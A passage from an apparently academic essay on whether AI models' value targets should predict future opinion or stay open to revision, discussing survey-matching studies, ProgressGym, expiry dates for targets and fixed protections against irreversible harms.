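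Liu and colleagues tested something different. For 75 questions that appeared in each of the last three survey waves, they measured how closely GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched each wave's answers. Both models matched the latest wave best, which Liu and colleagues suggest is because of present-day raters and the growth of online text. They included only countries that the models already matched about as well as a worldwide average of human answers did. If they judged this on the latest wave, as seems likely, the choice of countries would itself favour that wave.

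Liu and colleagues wanted a model that is up to date, meaning that it resembles people of about 2020 more than people of about 2006. Such a model may still be unable to predict opinions in 2040. Long-run tests also have less data than the survey's history suggests, because adding just one earlier wave would have cut the shared questions from 75 to 48. Opinions about chatbots have no comparable survey history.

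In 2024, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues published ProgressGym, which includes a series of models trained on text from nine centuries. One of its tasks is to predict the values of a later period from those of earlier ones. The text covers a much longer period than any survey, but most people in the 13th century could not write. The older models therefore reflect a small literate minority, and an apparent change in values between two centuries may be only a change in who could write.

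Even if a method predicted past opinions accurately, that would justify forecasts only over similar periods. The World Values Survey covers about four decades, so it might support a cautious estimate of what today's infants will say at 30, which later surveys could check. It can't support an estimate for people born in 2400, particularly if AI systems change how opinions form.

### Keeping the target open to revision

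A developer can try to leave later people able to change the target, rather than predict what they will want. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child has a right to an open future. She can use some rights only as an adult, but her parents can destroy them while she is a child, for instance by raising her without any education that would let her choose another life. Campos builds on this idea when he says that children have a present interest in becoming full citizens.

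The political theorist Dennis Thompson would treat present citizens as trustees of the democratic process, who must hand it on in working order so that later citizens can make their own decisions. Campos objects that a trustee stands above the people he protects, so trusteeship is not representation. That seems right, but it is a small problem here, because a limit that keeps later people's options open is not meant to represent them. Such a limit also works however many of them there are and whoever they turn out to be.

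An expiry date would be one such limit, so that a model could not go on using a target unless the developer had surveyed people again. How soon the target should expire depends on how fast the population changes. Suppose that one adult in 60 dies each year and a new adult takes their place, and that 40% of those who die would have said yes, compared with 80% of the new adults. The national share then rises by

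(0.8 − 0.4) / 60 ≈ 0.7 points a year

and a target would be 3 points out of date after four and a half years, even if nobody changed their mind. After 20 years it would be 13 points out.

New surveys will not correct a target if the model has already shaped the answers. A developer could test for this by having the model decline to discuss a topic with a random group of users, then later asking all users their opinion on it. With 5,000 people in each group, the difference between the shares holding a given opinion would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so the test could detect a shift of 3 points. It would miss slower effects, such as what people learn from friends who use the model, and it could not show what a generation would think if it had never encountered such a model.

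Later people also need the means to act on a change of mind. They would need a record of the questions, answers and weights used to build a target, so that they could see whose views it contains and rebuild it without those views. Keeping that record conflicts with promises to delete respondents' data, although a developer could keep group totals instead of individual answers. An institution that uses the model also needs staff who can work without it. If a benefits office dismisses everyone who knows how to judge an application, the people who later run it may have the right to drop the model but no practical way to do so.

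If every part of a target stays open to revision, the people who revise it may make it worse. Baumann warns that we might find later values repugnant. If a model's rules against deceiving children or degrading minorities expired every five years, those groups would have to win the argument again each time. A developer could let ordinary targets lapse on schedule and make such protections harder to repeal. This would make some present values hard for later majorities to change, and because nobody can know whether later people would agree, it has to be justified by the harm that the protections prevent.

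Being free to revise a target also does little for people who inherit an irreversible loss. In Hauser and colleagues' game, a group that received an empty pool could not have refilled it by voting. If a water authority uses a model to plan pumping from an aquifer that would take thousands of years to refill, an expiry date on the model's target would not help the people who find the aquifer dry. The developer would need a fixed rule now, such as requiring the model to warn the authority whenever a plan would remove more water than flows in, however many of today's residents favour the plan.
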